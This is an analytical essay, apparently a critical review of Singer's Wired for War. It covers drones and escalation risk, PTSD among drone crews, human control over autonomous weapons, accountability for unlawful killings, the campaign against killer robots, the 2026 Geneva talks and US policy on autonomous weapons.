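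The administration's reasoning is more troubling than the drones. If a military operation is not "hostilities" as long as the other side can't hurt Americans, then the more one-sided a war is, the less say Congress has in it. That would also apply to crewed bombers flying over a country with no air defenses, but drones let administrations make the argument much more often.

### Starting a conflict and escalating one

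Singer's argument is about the decision to use force. Once force has been used, drones may make war less likely. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, accepts that governments are more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft, but argues that they are less likely to retaliate when they lose a drone.

To test this, he ran seven war games with 28 players who had military experience, in teams of three to five. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator, and the other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

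None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams chose to strike, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is one in 35. One team that had lost a drone agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and one of its members jokingly suggested sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

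Seven games is a very small sample, and the games compared a lost drone with four deaths rather than with a lost crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg partly addressed this in a survey of 158 US military officers that varied what happened to the pilot. The officers favored a stronger response to the loss of a crewed plane even when the pilot survived. The drone teams still cared about losing a drone. One planned to send fighter jets to escort future drones, which would have put pilots back in danger.

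Real incidents fit the pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The best-known case is from June 20, 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says a wider war was avoided because the aircraft was a drone. President Donald Trump said much the same at the time, "We had nobody in the drone," and added that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

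Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped airstrikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that 150 people would die. He called that out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. So it mattered to his decision that no one was aboard the drone, but that had not stopped the military from preparing the strikes.

This restraint can also encourage attacks on drones, because shooting one down carries little risk if nobody retaliates. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were indeed more willing to do it. According to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". There may be more clashes, each less likely to escalate. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each led to war, the total risk of war would still rise by half.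 Neither the games nor the surveys can establish the real numbers.

The restraint also applies only to the side that loses the machine. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran retaliated by firing ballistic missiles at bases housing US troops.

### The duty to spare soldiers risk

Even if drones made war easier to start, that alone would not mean states should give them up. The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armed forces have a duty to protect their own people as far as they can. According to Walsh and Schulzke, he thinks it is wrong to deliberately expose soldiers to dangers that technology could spare them. If a drone can destroy a missile launcher as well as a pilot can, ordering the pilot to do it risks a life needlessly. The case for the PackBot is even clearer, since hardly anyone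 would send a person to deal with a roadside bomb just so that the public keeps taking war seriously.

One of Singer's arguments doesn't depend on drones causing more wars or worse ones. He imagines robots that work perfectly and stop a genocide without any sacrifice by the country that sends them. Even then, he argues, citizens who sacrifice nothing will treat war like any other policy and weigh it as they would a bridge toll. The rescue becomes "somewhat selfish charity", which a rich country offers when and where it likes, and only if the sacrifice is small enough. He does not conclude that the country should not intervene.

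This is a weak reply to Strawser. The people whom the robots save from genocide have little reason to care whether their rescuers felt how serious the decision was. If sacrifice keeps a democracy honest, the argument also seems to imply that soldiers should be kept in danger so that voters pay attention, which treats soldiers' lives as a means of educating voters.

In the 2012 article, Singer asks Congress to debate and vote on wars however the country fights them. This would protect democratic choice without putting anyone back in the cockpit, which he doesn't recommend. Strawser could accept this too, because the duty he describes concerns how to fight a war that is already justified. But the proposal would work only if Congress wanted the responsibility, and it did little to claim it over Libya.

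### The cubicle warrior

Drone crews are safe from enemy fire, but Singer argues that they suffer in other ways. One Predator pilot told him about seeing Americans killed on screen and then having "to go to a PTA meeting". At the Carnegie Council in 2009, Singer said, without giving a source, that drone crews had higher rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than many of the units physically in Iraq.

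Later studies don't support Singer's claim. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Anxiety Disorders*, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of the 1,084 US Air Force drone operators they surveyed reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. They put the rate among troops returning from deployment at 10 to 18 percent. Singer's phrase "many of the units" is vague, and some rear-area units in Iraq may have had a lower rate than drone operators, but the claim looks wrong as a comparison with soldiers in combat.

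The true rate of PTSD among crews is hard to measure. Their medical records showed it in fewer than 1 percent, perhaps because aircrew can lose their flying status if they are diagnosed. In a 2013 study for the US military's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

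## Human control of weapons and the campaign against killer robots

Singer also warns that people are gradually handing over the decision to fire to machines. Officers and officials kept assuring him that humans would always stay "in the loop", meaning that a person would order each attack. He expects armies to make one exception after another until this promise means very little.

The exceptions to human control start with staffing. Robots save manpower only if one person can run several of them. The Army's Future Combat Systems plan had two soldiers jointly supervising ten ground robots, which would still have needed permission to fire. But operators performed on average 50 percent worse with two drones than with one, and a NATO study called the goal of one person controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". So designers let the robots do more on their own. The enemy can also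 disarm a robot that needs permission to fire by jamming its radio link, so officers want a backup plan for when the robot is cut off.

Some threats leave no time for a person to decide, so C-RAM fires at incoming shells automatically. Several companies had built robots that find a sniper and point a laser at him, and an officer told Singer that such a robot can also shoot the sniper. People object less to a robot that returns fire than to one that fires first. Singer expects that once robots have a good record in these limited roles, armies will trust them with more.

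### Whether one exception leads to the next

These pressures are real, but none of them forces an army to let a machine choose whom to kill. If performance halves when an operator takes on a second drone, two drones achieve no more than one did. That is a good reason to automate the flying but a poor one to automate the firing, which takes up far less of an operator's time.

A robot that loses its radio link can stop or go home. In Ukraine, drone makers have responded to jamming in two ways. They connect some drones to their pilots with miles of fiber-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and keeps a person in control until impact. They equip other drones with software that takes over some control after the pilot has chosen a target, following it for the last few hundred meters.

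Lack of time is a strong argument for firing automatically at an incoming shell, because waiting can kill everyone underneath it. The argument is weaker for a sniper. In Singer's example, the sniper might escape while a human decides, but there may also be a family behind the same window.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, judges autonomous weapons by where they would fight. He thinks they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. If he is right, an army can accept automatic air defense without accepting armed robots that patrol a city on their own.

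The record also suggests that any shift away from human control is gradual. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, the automatic gun from which C-RAM derives, on a ship in 1980, according to *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report against autonomous weapons. More than twenty years later, the armed ground robots that Singer described still needed a person to fire them.

But Singer is mostly predicting how armies will behave, and an exception can allow more than it seems to. He cites a 2006 Pentagon study that proposed letting armed robots destroy enemy weapons but not "suspected combatants". The robots could shoot at a tank or a jeep but not at the people in it, which in practice would let them kill people without anyone having to acknowledge it.

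### Iran Air 655

Singer argues that a human in the loop can already be a formality. His main example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computer system that tracks aircraft and can direct missiles at them. In Singer's account, Aegis showed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew trusted the symbol over data showing a civilian plane on a steady course, and none of the 18 people in the command crew questioned the computer's identification.

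The Pentagon's investigation that summer, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Aegis had worked as designed, and its recordings showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. One had also picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left, and attributed it to the airliner. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only a few minutes to decide. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data. They also noted that an officer had warned the captain the plane might be a commercial airliner.

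On this evidence the crew did not defer to the computer, and they would have done better if they had. The Navy had an interest in clearing an expensive new system, but the investigators did recommend changes to its displays because the large screens did not show an aircraft's altitude, so the design probably contributed to the mistake. Still, Singer's claim that the crew had "only veto power" doesn't fit his own account, in which Aegis was in its least autonomous mode and the crew had to authorize the shot.

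His other example is much better. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied planes that the system had classified as enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong.

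### Who answers for an unlawful killing

If a weapon kills unlawfully and nobody ordered that particular attack, it isn't clear whom a court should punish. In *Killer Robots* (2007), published two years before Singer's book, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame a commander or a programmer for a choice that neither could predict or control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

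Singer was more hopeful. In *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, a 2009 article for The New Atlantis, he wrote that a programmer whose mistake destroys a village should face criminal prosecution, not just a fine that the employer's insurance pays. He thought a commander should answer for harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. He also wanted a clear record of who had designed, built, owned and used each machine.

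These rules would deal well with carelessness. They don't solve Sparrow's hardest case, in which everyone was careful and the machine did something nobody could have foreseen. A law could still make the manufacturer or the state pay the victims, but that is compensation rather than punishment. Human control doesn't guarantee punishment either. The United States punished nobody for Iran Air 655, and in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

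Another approach is to build machines that are less likely to kill unlawfully. In *Responses to "Robots at War" in Wilson Quarterly* (2009), Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who had just published a book on teaching robots right from wrong, accepted most of Singer's argument. They agreed that the logic of war is driving the trend toward autonomous weapons and that keeping humans in the loop is "already an illusion". But they complained that he had not mentioned using artificial intelligence to reduce the ethical problems. They argued that if machines become clever enough to fight as he expects, the same advances could make them more sensitive to ethical situations in war.

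This is a fair criticism of the excerpt, though Allen and Wallach conceded that readers of their own book might reasonably conclude the task is impossible. They worried that too much pessimism would make people fatalistic, and parts of the excerpt do read that way. But even a robot that usually behaved well would sometimes make mistakes, and someone would still have to answer for them.

### From the book to the campaign

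Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, called for international rules on autonomous weapons in 2007, before Singer raised his concerns in *Wired for War*. Sharkey and Sparrow helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In March 2010 Singer testified at *Rise of the Drones*, a House subcommittee hearing, where he put the book's questions about policy, law and ethics to Congress but did not call for a ban. Later that year Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged the UN to take up the subject.

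*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, draws on all of this work. It quotes Alston's complaint that human rights groups had almost entirely ignored the issue, and it takes its distinction between automatic and autonomous machines from Sharkey. It uses Singer's comparison of the Predator to the Model T Ford to present the drone as only the first generation of its kind, and it cites him on how robots make war easier to start and killing more impersonal.

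Singer's most useful contribution was his point that human supervision of weapons can be weak. A Human Rights Watch report quotes him as saying that a C-RAM operator has half a second to override the machine and that few are willing to. The report counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even if a person can override it, when the supervision is too limited to matter. Singer's description of C-RAM helps show why the definition needs to cover weapons with an override that operators are unlikely to use.

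None of this shows that the book caused the campaign. The report's main arguments are that robots could not tell a frightened civilian from a fighter and that nobody would be accountable for their crimes. The first comes from the laws of war, and Sparrow had already made a version of the second. The report's remedy followed the treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both of which Human Rights Watch had campaigned for. A campaign would probably have started without *Wired for War*, though it would perhaps have had fewer good examples.

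Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. A month later Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, asked governments to suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

The campaign wanted a treaty against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which was more than Singer had asked for. In the New Atlantis article he wrote that countries must either ban these systems soon or work out laws for them, without choosing between the two. The rules he proposed come close to a ban on use, since a robot acting alone could use only non-lethal weapons and a person would have to authorize lethal ones, but armies could still have built the machines. In the excerpt he sounds resigned to them, writing that they "make too much sense to the people who matter."

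The campaign against killer robots asked for less than *Wired for War* might suggest, because a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect remotely flown drones, which also worried Singer.

Some roboticists object that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that robots do not panic or take revenge, so they might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. The Vincennes incident supports this argument, since the crew made their mistakes under stress while the computer had the right data. Human Rights Watch replies that emotions also protect civilians. Soldiers can feel compassion, and they may refuse a dictator's order to fire on their own people, but robots would obey it.

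A better reply comes from Ramos's experience. In 2009 his snipers and machine-gun team all reported enemy movement. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. He thinks a system that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but he would still want a person to decide. This arrangement would keep much of the benefit Arkin hopes for, except when there is no time to heed a warning.

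### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Supporters of binding rules had high hopes for its review conference in November 2026. On October 29, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

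Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker overnight. Most countries had at first supported negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia still refused. By half past three, the proposal no longer included the prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".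 Løvold clearly favors a treaty, but Stanciuc gives the same account of the outcome. A group of government experts will report in 2028, and the rules it produces may be binding or optional.

The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one without Russia and the United States, as others did with landmines. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, which might not include several of those most likely to build the weapons.

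### American policy

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued on November 21, 2012. *Losing Humanity* had come out only two days earlier, so it could not have prompted the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Any part of the department that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption.

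The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this wording when it reissued the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The written rule was flexible from the start, whereas Singer had expected a firm rule to be gradually weakened by exceptions.

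On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid update and asked how the department would limit the risks if it cut back testing or restricted operators' judgment in order to field weapons faster.

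Congress may set its own rules. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to stop them, and record how they select targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon itself has requested a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test the weapons.

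The Pentagon has also pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the department took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March.

In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would put the military's scattered drone programs under a four-star officer. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October. Its approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, which, despite the command's name, need not choose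 their own targets.

### Software that selects targets

Software that selects targets can weaken human control even when a person fires every weapon. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said after the Geneva talks that armies are already using AI for targeting on the battlefield, Løvold reports. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should change so that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. Someone who only approves the software's targets can end up like the Patriot crews, formally in charge but inclined to trust the machine.
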